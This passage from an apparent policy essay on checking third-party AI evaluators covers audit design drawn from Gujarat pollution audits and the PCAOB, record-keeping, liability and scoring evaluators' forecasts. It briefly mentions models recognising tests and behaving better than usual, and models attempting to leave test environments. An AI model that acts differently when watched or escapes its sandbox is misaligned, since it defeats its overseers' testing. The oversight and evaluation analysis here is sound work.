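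| The model recognised the test and behaved better than usual | Sometimes, from its recorded reasoning | Rarely |

Developers have promised very little outside checking, even of their own tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety plans of 12 companies. The best plan scored 50% for having outsiders repeat the company's evaluations, and five plans scored zero. The best score for having outsiders vet the testing methods was 25%. These scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises.

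### The Gujarat pollution experiment

The best experimental evidence on how to check private auditors comes from factories in Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly emissions audit to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

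Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants over two years. They picked those plants at random and left the others under the old rules for comparison. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
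- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

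Under the old rules, much of the reporting was false. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting still continued. For particles, auditors under the new rules put 39% of plants in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

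Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for plants far over the limit.

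The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Because every plant in the scheme got the whole package, the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the comparison group, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered. But the researchers did not vary accuracy pay at random, so something else could have caused the rise. They also argue that the parts depend on each other, because a plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings, and a reputation for leniency would be valuable even with back-checks if plants still chose their auditors.

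### Which parts transfer to AI

Random assignment could work for AI evaluators, even though there are only a few dozen worldwide. Only 42 audit firms took part in the first year of Gujarat's experiment with random assignment. But those auditors all measured the same pollutants in the same way, whereas a biosecurity team cannot take over a study of deceptive models. An overseer would have to assign evaluators at random within each speciality, and some specialities may have only two or three credible teams.

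The practice of setting a fee that covers the cost of proper work is easy to apply to AI evaluation, but evaluators also need enough time. SecureBio had too few days to test Astra, and no fee would have made up for that.

Back-checks are harder to apply to AI systems. The colleges could return to the same chimney ten days later with the same instruments, but a developer can change a model, its instructions or its safety filters overnight, and a second team may then be testing a different system. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

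If the developer keeps an exact copy of the system, repeating a test of a model can be a better check than repeating an emissions reading at a chimney, because the preserved model can attempt the same task a thousand times, while the smoke from the first reading can't be measured again.

Two teams can get different results by chance even if both do everything correctly. Suppose each team gives a model 20 attempts at a task that it completes 20% of the time. Their totals will differ by four or more successes in about one comparison out of six, so one team could report a success rate of 30% and the other 10%. With 200 attempts each, a 20-point gap would almost never arise by chance. An overseer should therefore decide how many attempts a re-performance needs before treating a difference as an error.

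Paying for accuracy is the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to apply to AI evaluation, because the scheme could treat the second reading as the truth. With AI models, the first team may be better at getting a model to do difficult things. If it gets a model to carry out a working cyberattack and the second team can't, that failure doesn't refute the first result. Paying for agreement would then penalize the more skilled team. Such pay could work for tests with fixed tasks and scoring. For open-ended searches, an overseer could pay a bonus for each dangerous behaviour that another team confirms. Overseers could also measure accuracy by checking evaluators' forecasts of later events.

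Better audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator acted on bad results. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the plants in the study. Under the voluntary White House accord, nobody has comparable power over an AI developer that ignores an accurate evaluation.

### What an AI evaluator must keep

A second team can repeat a test only if the first team kept enough information about it. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on how researchers report AI evaluations and identified missing details about methods as one of three main problems. They also tried to fill in a standard summary for several models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, they list 11 capability scores but no metric for six of them. Readers can see that the model scored 35.2 on a reasoning test called ZebraLogic,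 but not exactly what the number measures.

An evaluator should first record the version number of the model it tested, and that number should refer to one preserved copy. A product name is not enough, because a developer may update a model without renaming it. The evaluator should also record any standing instructions and safety filters that were active, and keep the full text of every prompt, since small changes in wording can alter a score considerably.

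The record should list the tools the model could use, such as a web browser or a command line. It should also list the limits on time and number of attempts, because a model that fails a task in ten minutes may succeed in ten hours. The logs should cover every run, including failed ones and those from before the evaluator settled on its final method. Otherwise an inspector cannot tell whether the evaluator tried several methods and reported only the one whose results it preferred.

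Scoring rules need the same care. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that a language model often scores the answers in automated tests. The evaluator must then also record the scoring model's version and instructions, because an updated scorer may give different marks to the same answers. When people do the scoring, Dhar and colleagues want the scorers' criteria and instructions recorded.

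Excluding runs from an evaluation can change its conclusion. Suppose a model completes 12 of 50 dangerous tasks, and the evaluator excludes 10 of the failures because a tool crashed. The success rate rises from 24% to 30%. If the developer's policy requires extra safeguards at 25%, the exclusions trigger that requirement. Excluding the runs may be reasonable, but the evaluator should save them and explain why it left them out.

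Embedded evaluators may not be able to keep their own records. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, for instance, the researchers' work stayed on the company's devices. An inspector would need the developer's cooperation to read records held this way, sometimes years later. The contract could require the developer to preserve the files while the evaluator keeps a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files that would come out differently if anyone altered them. The hash would reveal tampering without disclosing confidential information. It would not stop the developer from deleting the files, so the contract would also need a penalty for deletion.

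### How the PCAOB inspects audit firms

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had overstated its profits while paying the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. The board decides which firms may audit listed companies, and it investigates and fines those firms.

PCAOB inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They choose some of each firm's audits, many of them because they look risky, and read the working papers on the parts most likely to contain mistakes. They check whether the firm gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, without redoing the audit, and record a deficiency if it did not. The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with at least one such failure.

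The deficiency rate that inspectors report covers only the audits they inspected. Suppose a firm carries out 500 audits, and inspectors pick 50 of the riskiest and find deficiencies in 20. The reported rate is 40%, but the rate across all 500 is probably lower, because the other 450 were probably easier to get right. Fewer than 20 of the companies may have published false accounts, since an auditor can skip a check on figures that happen to be correct. If one deficient audit in ten missed a real misstatement, only 2 of the 50 opinions would be wrong. If the rate fell to 30% the following year, the cause could be better auditing or an easier selection. Inspecting a random sample each year as well would help show which.

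AI evaluators complete far fewer projects than accounting firms, so their deficiency rates would be unreliable. If an overseer inspects five files from an evaluator whose work is deficient 10% of the time, it has a 59% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the work is deficient 40% of the time, that chance is still about 8%. Describing each deficiency would be more informative than publishing a percentage.

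The PCAOB withholds its criticisms of a firm's quality controls for 12 months and does not publish them if the firm fixes the problems in that time. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treats this restricted transparency as a possible model for AI. This policy gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but clients remain unaware of them in the meantime.

Raji and colleagues also collected evidence on whether PCAOB inspections work. One study found that auditors subject to inspection did better work than those the board was not allowed to inspect, who typically audited foreign companies. This finding is only suggestive, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Another study found that inspections pushed weaker auditors out of the market.

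### An oversight board for AI auditors

Raji and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, either within a public agency or as a separate public-interest body. It would monitor auditors and set the scope and standards of their work. It could discipline those who broke the rules, require companies to change auditors from time to time, and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. That last rule might not cover Accenture, whose conflict comes from promoting Anthropic's tools to other businesses, so a board for AI evaluators would need a broader ban.

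The board might also vet auditors before they get access to a company's systems. A public register would list every audit, with at least a summary available to the public or approved readers. A national system for reporting AI incidents would help decide whom to audit, much as complaints about a nursing home help predict what its next inspection will find.

Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to a state licence. They argue that licensing shrinks the supply of auditors just as demand is growing, and that studies of other professions give mixed evidence on whether it improves quality. A regulator could still supervise accreditation. But a professional body may hesitate to expel its own members, so the board would need the power to expel them itself.

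In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before, which is a reason to rotate them. But an auditor learns how a company works over time, and a replacement has to start again. A compromise would be to rotate the person who signs the report and keep some of the team, as happens under US accounting rules.

The hardest problem for such a board would be deciding what counts as good work. Accounting inspectors can compare an audit with detailed standards, but AI evaluation has few equivalents. Even with detailed standards, inspectors can disagree. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made food inspectors more accurate and consistent. An AI oversight board could have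 two inspectors independently read some of the same files to find out how often they disagree.

Common standards are starting to appear. The international network wrote its guidance partly for third-party evaluators. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) systematically reviews evaluation practices, and its researchers were already using that review in a Delphi study of possible consensus standards. A Delphi study surveys experts over several rounds, and between rounds they see the group's answers and can revise their own.

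Inspectors could check an evaluator's work against the points on which experts agree. Where experts remain divided, penalising an evaluator for choosing one side would be unfair, though an inspector could still ask for its reasons. Consensus can also be wrong. According to the review, its reliance on highly cited work may under-represent emerging or marginal views, and a new method for detecting deception might well start out as one of these.

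### METR's correction and the Hugging Face investigation

METR estimates AI models' "time horizons", the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It tests models on tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to their successes and failures. In March 2026 METR corrected its estimates, lowering those for recent models by up to 20%. It discussed the statistics in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

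A 20% cut would reduce a time-horizon estimate of 300 minutes to 240. If time horizons double every four months, that difference equals less than six weeks of progress, so it hardly affects the long-term trend. But if a law imposed duties on every model above 250 minutes, the cut would exempt this model.

Repeating the tasks would not have exposed a statistical error if the second team had also used METR's formula. An inspector would have had to rework the calculation from the raw results. Overseers therefore need statisticians as well as people who can run models.

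Penalising evaluators who learn of an error and leave it uncorrected makes more sense than penalising those who correct one. Punishing METR for a correction, for example, would discourage other evaluators from disclosing their own errors. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build AI safety tests, finds no established norms for when to revise or retire a test. An oversight board could start by requiring evaluators who change a figure to keep the old one visible, explain the change and tell anyone known to have relied on the old figure. Dhar and colleagues suggest that those who publish evaluation results should also name a team to handle challenges and set deadlines for its replies.

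The Hugging Face investigation would be harder to check, because the researchers had only six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents. Nobody can repeat the breach, but the logs do not change, so another team could repeat the analysis if OpenAI allowed it.

An inspector could also check a sample of what the agents produced. Suppose the agents made 1,000 claims about the logs, and the inspector checked 50 at random and found 5 wrong. The best estimate of the error rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

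Checking this sample would not uncover events the agents missed. To find those, someone would have to read logs that the agents had dismissed as unimportant. If one dismissed log in a thousand contained something that mattered, a person who read 100 of them would have less than a 10% chance of finding one. The researchers' findings about what OpenAI's agents did are therefore easier to verify than any suggestion that those agents did nothing else. The researchers declared the limits of their evidence, which helps an inspector decide where to look but does not justify a stronger conclusion.

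### Should evaluators be liable for false assurance?

People harmed by a dangerous model might want to sue the evaluator that found it acceptable. Liability would make evaluators pay for some of the harm that false assurance does to outsiders, but it could also drive good evaluators out of the field or lead them to write reports that avoid firm conclusions.

Full liability would probably drive evaluators out of the market. In the earlier example, false assurance costs $2 billion. If a careful evaluator has a 1% chance of giving false assurance, its expected damages are $20 million per engagement, which no sensible evaluator would accept for a $5 million fee.

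Liability for negligence is more promising, because an evaluator would pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. But it may not deter a small organisation. Suppose skipping part of a test saves an evaluator $1 million but raises the chance of a $2 billion disaster to 3%, and victims could prove negligence half the time. If the evaluator could pay in full, its expected damages would be $30 million. But if it has only $10 million to lose, its expected loss is $150,000, which is less than the $1 million it saves.

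Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could tell careful evaluators from careless ones. With $100 million of cover, the careless evaluator would cost its insurer $1.5 million on average, and a premium that reflected this would cancel out what the evaluator saves by being careless. But the insurer would have to know how the evaluator works to set such a premium.

Inspection can deter the same conduct with a much smaller penalty. If an overseer reads 20% of an evaluator's files and notices 80% of the skipped work in them, any fine above $6.25 million makes skipping unprofitable. Inspection therefore looks like the better deterrent for most poor work. Lawsuits would still be useful when an evaluator invents results or hides what it found, and they can compensate victims, which a fine paid to the state does not.

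A nervous evaluator could write a true but useless report, stating only that it "performed procedures agreed with the developer and expresses no opinion on safety". Brundage and colleagues want a standard report structure that sets out the scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, which would make evasion easier to spot. But if evaluators had to give an opinion and could be sued only for being too lenient, they would tend to raise false alarms.

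Outsiders who criticise technology companies run legal risks. Raji and colleagues describe a cease-and-desist order against New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising, and Instagram's legal threats against the German group AlgorithmWatch.

Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors" that would legally protect good-faith testing and auditing if the auditor follows established best practices. An evaluator could earn this protection by keeping full records, disclosing its limits and drawing only conclusions its evidence supports, and would lose it by faking a test or suppressing a result.

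They add that protection for evaluators must not create a liability gap, in which nobody has to pay for the harm. This could happen if lawmakers also protect developers. One version of California's SB 813 gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Adding a safe harbor for evaluators to that version could have left a person injured by a certified model with little chance of recovering money from either the developer or the evaluator.

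## How to score an evaluator's forecasts

Many of an evaluator's most important claims are forecasts, which an overseer can check only by waiting and comparing them with what happens. An inspector can find out from the evaluator's files whether it kept its logs and calculated correctly, but not whether its forecasts will come true. To score them, the overseer needs forecasts precise enough to check and a scoring method that doesn't reward evaluators for saying something other than what they believe.

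### Forecasts, measurements and recommendations

"The model completed 12 of 50 hacking tasks" is a measurement, which a second team can check by repeating the test. "There is a 5% chance that criminals will use this model to shut down a hospital within a year" is a forecast. "The developer should delay the release" is a recommendation, which depends on the forecast and on how bad the harm and the delay would be. In the earlier cost example, refusing a model was better for society as a whole once the risk passed 2.4%, but better for the developer only once it passed 20%. Two evaluators who both put the risk at 5% could therefore make opposite recommendations, even though their forecasts would get the same score.

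Evaluation reports often fail to separate test results from forecasts. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators choose tasks that stand in for a real danger, test whether the model can do them, and trigger some action, such as holding back the release, if it can. If the model fails the tasks, people assume it is safe. That assumption is a forecast, but nobody has given it a probability.

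Predicting what the next model will do is even harder. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators would have to know which abilities appear before the dangerous ones, and how long before. They wrote in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of such predictions, and might not see enough new generations of models to build one before dangerous models arrive.

### Rewriting "unlikely to pose serious risk"

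A report that calls a model "unlikely to pose serious risk" is almost impossible to prove wrong. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean 1% and another 30%, and in the cost example the first figure supports release while the second opposes it. The phrase also sets no deadline and leaves "serious" undefined. An evaluator could write this instead:

> If the developer releases version 3.2 by 1 March 2027 with the safeguards listed here, there is a 4% probability that the overseer's incident panel will conclude by 1 March 2028 that the model gave substantial help in a cyberattack costing more than $10 million.

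This version has a probability, a date, a condition and a named judge. The judge should be neither the developer nor the evaluator, since both would prefer a particular answer. The judge also needs access to the evidence. If nobody traces an attack back to the model, the judge will record that nothing happened, which makes any evaluator that gave a low probability look more accurate than it was.

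Panels are expensive, but the overseer doesn't have to settle every question. Lehmann (2024) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that scoring keeps its good properties even when there is only some chance that anyone will check a forecast. An overseer could investigate a random fifth of the questions, for example, as long as evaluators can't guess which ones.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

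Let *p* be the probability an evaluator assigns to an event, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score of one forecast is (*p* − *x*)², and an evaluator's overall score is the average across all its forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25.

This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an evaluator gets the best expected score by stating what it believes. Suppose it believes the probability is *q* but states *p*. Its expected score is

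*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) give this short proof in *Foresight Arena*, their design for a benchmark of AI forecasters. The evaluator can't change the last term, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The term before it is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. An evaluator that believes the risk is 30% expects to score 0.21 if it reports 30% and 0.25 if it reports 10%.

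Many reasonable-looking rules don't have this property. If the overseer scored the gap between *p* and *x* without squaring it, the same evaluator would expect a score of 0.42 for honestly saying 30% and a better score, 0.30, for saying 0%, so the rule would reward evaluators for giving false assurance.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to whatever happened: ln *p* if the event occurs and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. Metaculus, a forecasting website, bases all its scores on this rule. Its *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting the chance of rolling a six. Someone who states the true probability, about 17%, averages −0.45, compared with −0.54 for someone who says 5% and −0.51 for someone who says 30%.

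The two rules score confident mistakes very differently. If an event happens after an evaluator gave it a 1% chance, the Brier score is 0.98, compared with 0.998 for a forecast of 0.1%. The logarithmic scores for the same forecasts are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecast of 0% would score minus infinity. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, find that conclusions about forecasters can vary greatly from one proper rule to another, so an overseer should commit to a rule before seeing any results.

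Proper scoring guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only for an evaluator that cares solely about its score. In the example, saying 10% instead of 30% worsened the expected score by 0.04. If the overseer pays evaluators $1 million for each Brier point, that dishonesty costs the evaluator $40,000 on average. In an earlier example, a harsh report cost an evaluator $1.5 million in expected income from the developer. To outweigh that loss through scores alone, the overseer would have to pay $37.5 million a point, so scoring can't replace rules about who pays and appoints evaluators.

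### A worked example

Suppose two evaluators forecast the same ten events, and two of the events occur.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| The two events that occurred | 20% each | 70% each |
| One event that did not occur | 20% | 70% |
| The other seven, which did not occur | 20% each | 5% each |
| Average Brier score | 0.16 | 0.069 |
| Average logarithmic score | −0.50 | −0.23 |

A's Brier score is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16. B's is (2 × 0.3² + 0.7² + 7 × 0.05²) / 10, or about 0.069. Lower scores are better, and B's is 57% lower than A's.

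B scores better even though A is perfectly calibrated. Forecasts are well calibrated when events occur as often as the stated probabilities imply. A said 20% every time, and 20% of the events occurred. B gave 70% to three events, two of which occurred, and 5% to seven others, none of which occurred, so its probabilities were slightly off.

What A lacks is any ability to separate the events that will happen from those that won't, which statisticians call resolution. Anyone who knew that about a fifth of such events occur could have made A's forecasts without testing anything. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use a standard formula that splits the Brier score into these parts:

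Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events occur, so it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for both evaluators. Calibration error is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the forecast probability and how often events given that probability occurred. Resolution is the average, again over all forecasts, of the squared gap between that frequency and the overall frequency of 20%. Adding uncertainty and calibration error and subtracting resolution gives A a score of 0.16 + 0 − 0 = 0.16 and B a score of 0.16 + 0.002 − 0.093 = 0.069.

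The difference matters for decisions. If these were forecasts about ten models, and a regulator refused any model with a forecast risk above 10%, it would refuse all ten using A's forecasts but only three using B's, including both of the harmful ones.

An evaluator can also separate cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Suppose evaluator C had said 60% for the two events that occurred and 50% for the other eight. It would score 0.232, worse than A, although its forecasts perfectly separate the events that occurred from those that did not. With enough past forecasts, a regulator could learn to read C's 60% as "yes" and its 50% as "no". This is a good reason to publish calibration and resolution separately, as well as the total score.

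### Rare catastrophes

The Brier score is least useful for the events that people worry about most. If the true risk of a catastrophe is 1%, an evaluator that forecasts 0% has an expected score of 0.0100, and one that forecasts 1% has an expected score of 0.0099. The scores differ by only 0.0001, even though the first evaluator has told the public that the catastrophe can't happen.

The logarithmic score is better than the Brier score at penalizing evaluators who underestimate a small risk. Forecasting 0.1% when the true risk is 1% makes the expected Brier score less than 1% worse, but makes the expected logarithmic score about 25% worse. An overseer that used the logarithmic score would probably need to set a minimum allowed forecast, such as 0.1%, because if an evaluator forecast 0% and the event happened, the penalty would be infinite and no later forecasts could make up for it.

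But the evaluator is penalized only if the catastrophe happens. Over 20 independent forecasts with a true risk of 1% each, there is an 82% chance that nothing happens, and the evaluator that said 0.1% every time will then score better than one that said 1%. Even a large penalty may not deter an evaluator from understating the risk. Lehmann gives the example of an employee asked for the chance that their firm will go bankrupt. If the firm fails, it can't pay for a good forecast, so the safest answer is always zero, and a global catastrophe raises the same problem.

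It is more practical to ask about intermediate events that happen often enough to score. For example, an evaluator could forecast whether a second team will get past the model's safeguards within 40 hours, or whether the developer will record an attempt by the model to leave its test environment within three months. Forecasts like these, with true probabilities between 10% and 90%, quickly show who understands the system. They are still only indirect evidence about catastrophes. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can show which warning signs must come before a catastrophe, and an evaluator who is very good at predicting failed safeguards could still be very bad at predicting a disaster that happens without them.

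The worst approach is to judge evaluators only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public about the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists won their final appeal in 2015. Lerch and colleagues simulated one forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and another who always predicted far too high. Across all cases, the first had an average error of 0.64 and the second 2.51. Among the 5% of cases with the most extreme outcomes, the second looked better, with an error of 1.16 against 1.35. An overseer that reviewed forecasts only after disasters would similarly favour evaluators that raise false alarms, so it needs to score every forecast, including those about models that caused no trouble.

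### Small samples

Even a large difference in skill can take a long time to show up in scores. Suppose one evaluator's true average Brier score is 0.16 and another's is 0.13, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. An overseer wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (statisticians call this 80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a gap where none exists. It needs

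((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 / 0.03)² ≈ 350 questions.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Halving the gap would quadruple the number of questions needed. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also reach roughly 350 for their benchmark, though they look for a smaller gap of 0.02 and assume less noise. For the two evaluators who put the chance of catastrophe at 0% and 1%, the formula requires about 3,100 questions, around 31 of which would have to end in catastrophe.

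An evaluator that answers 15 questions in each of six engagements a year would need almost four years to reach 350. Even that is optimistic, because forecasts about the same model tend to go wrong together, for instance if the evaluator has misjudged how capable the model is. If the errors on any two such forecasts have a correlation of 0.2, 15 questions about one model provide only about as much information as four independent ones.

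Overseers can still use scores to spot bad evaluators quickly. A and B differed by 0.09 in the worked example, and with the same amount of noise an overseer would need only about 38 questions to detect a gap that wide. It seems reasonable to use scores to decide whose files to inspect first, but much less reasonable to rank the five best evaluators by score or withdraw a licence after one bad year.

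### Warnings that prevent the event

Brier scoring, in which lower scores are better, can penalize an evaluator whose warning helps prevent the harm it forecast. If an evaluator warns that a model has a 40% chance of causing a serious break-in, the developer may add safeguards in response, and no break-in may occur. The evaluator would then score 0.16, while a complacent rival that forecast 5% would score 0.0025.

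Sometimes no forecast could be right, because the forecast changes the outcome. Suppose a developer repairs a model whenever the evaluator puts the risk of harm above 50%, the repair always works, and harm is certain without it. The harm then occurs if the evaluator forecasts 10% but not if it forecasts 90%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes this problem with a pandemic forecast that causes the government to act. It proposes forecasting the outcome separately for each possible response.

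The evaluator in the first example would then make two forecasts: 40% if the developer releases the model without changes, and 5% if it first adds the safeguards. The overseer scores only the forecast whose condition came true, so the evaluator no longer loses points when someone acts on its warning.

The condition needs careful wording. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives another pandemic example. Governments are more likely to require masks when an outbreak is severe, so a forecaster could honestly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they believe masks save lives. Similarly, a developer may release a model unchanged mainly when its private tests look reassuring. A forecast conditional on that decision would understate the danger of releasing the model whatever the tests showed. The question should therefore be what would happen if the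 developer released the model unchanged tomorrow, with everything else as it is today.

Conditional forecasts can also reward an evaluator for lying. Suppose the true risk is 30% without changes and 5% with safeguards, and the developer adds safeguards only if the evaluator puts the risk of an unchanged release above 50%. An honest evaluator says 30%, the developer releases the model unchanged, and the evaluator's expected score is 0.21. If the evaluator says 60% instead, the developer adds the safeguards, and the overseer can score only the easy 5% forecast, not the false 60% one. The evaluator then gets a better expected score of 0.05. Boeken and colleagues give a similar case, in which lying about the option not taken improves the expected score from 0.25 to 0.19, and they prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general.

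One mathematical remedy requires the decision-maker to give every option some chance of being chosen, but no responsible developer would release a dangerous model at random. A developer could instead keep a copy of the unmodified model and let a second team attack it in a closed environment. That would settle forecasts about whether the original safeguards would have failed, but it wouldn't show what criminals would have done with the model.

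### Gaming the score

An evaluator can improve its average Brier score by answering only easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster with an average of *p*(1 − *p*) should skip every question whose true probability lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even if it knows that probability exactly. An evaluator that averages 0.09 would therefore skip every question between 10% and 90%, the range where a developer or regulator most needs help.

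The obvious fix is to require every evaluator to answer a common set of questions. This is easy for public models but hard for confidential ones, because METR may be the only evaluator with enough access to answer properly. In *An IRT forecasting model*, Bo, Budescu and colleagues partly solve this by borrowing a method from educational testing that accounts for each question's difficulty when rating a forecaster. But the overseer can learn how hard a question is only if several evaluators have answered it.

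Evaluators can also copy each other's forecasts, which makes the group look more certain than it is. Sempere and Lawsen show that when a site scores people relative to the crowd and adds up the results, someone who knows nothing about a question does at least as well by entering the crowd's average as by skipping the question. One of them, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, believed that a new user could reach the top 100 within months by doing this without any thought.

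Sealed forecasts prevent copying before the deadline. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's system, each forecaster combines its probabilities with a secret random number and publishes only a cryptographic hash of the result. After the deadline, it reveals the probabilities and the random number, and anyone can check them against the hash. Without the random number, a rival could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and look for a match.

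Prizes for the highest rank create a different problem, because they can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, consider two forecasters who think an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening, respectively. Only the one with the better score wins. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If it reports 95% instead, it wins if the event happens, which it thinks has an 80% chance. The winner of a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results said he had modelled his rivals' likely entries and chosen the submission most likely to win a prize.

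A regulator that gave its largest contract to the top-scoring evaluator would encourage the same exaggeration. It could instead pay each evaluator according to its own score, or award the contract by a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a suitable lottery makes honesty the best strategy, and that no rule without randomness can always do so. The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random, and an overseer could do the same while giving accurate evaluators better odds.

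Competition can also make evaluators secretive. Sempere and Lawsen note that most forecasts on one popular site had blank comments, perhaps because explaining a forecast helps rivals. An evaluator that hid a newly discovered weakness to protect its score would do real damage, so the duty to report dangers has to take priority over any scoring scheme.

### Questions that may never resolve

Overseers can't look up the answers to some of the most important questions. Nobody will find out whether a cancelled model would have caused a disaster, and a forecast about the next 50 years won't help to judge an evaluator today. Peer-comparison scoring rewards forecasters for agreeing with each other rather than with the outcome.

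In what Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides skilled forecasters into groups and scores each person by how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, using ten short-term questions with checkable answers, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group was told that its most accurate members, by Brier score, would win $100 prizes. The second competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of expert forecasters, and the third group's prizes were awarded by lottery. On the main measure, the second group was about as accurate as the first, and both did better than the third.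 On another measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

This result is encouraging, but the test was easier than real use would be. The expert panel's members had strong track records and were competing to predict the real outcomes, so the second group had a reliable target. Two groups of AI evaluators predicting each other's views about a catastrophe would not have one.

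The method's main weakness is that it discourages people from using what only they know. Lehmann illustrates this with a game in which two players win if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Suppose an embedded evaluator has seen internal logs and puts a risk at 30%, but expects evaluators outside the company to say 5%. Under peer comparison, it would score best by forecasting 5%. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But large teams won't work for AI evaluators if the fact is covered by a nondisclosure agreement and only six people have access to it.

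Forecasters could also agree on a lazy answer. If everyone says that the risk is zero, nobody can improve their score by researching the question and giving a different answer. Anonymous groups make such agreements harder, but anonymity is difficult in such a small field. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of scoring answers that nobody can check and concluded that the evidence for them was too sparse and weak to recommend using them in policy yet. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose peer comparison as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores.

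For AI evaluators, even that role should probably carry no money or penalties, because an evaluator that was the only one to see a danger would get the worst score. If an overseer has the resources to find the true answers to even a few questions, it would do better to choose those questions at random and score evaluators against the answers.

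## What published forecasting records have shown

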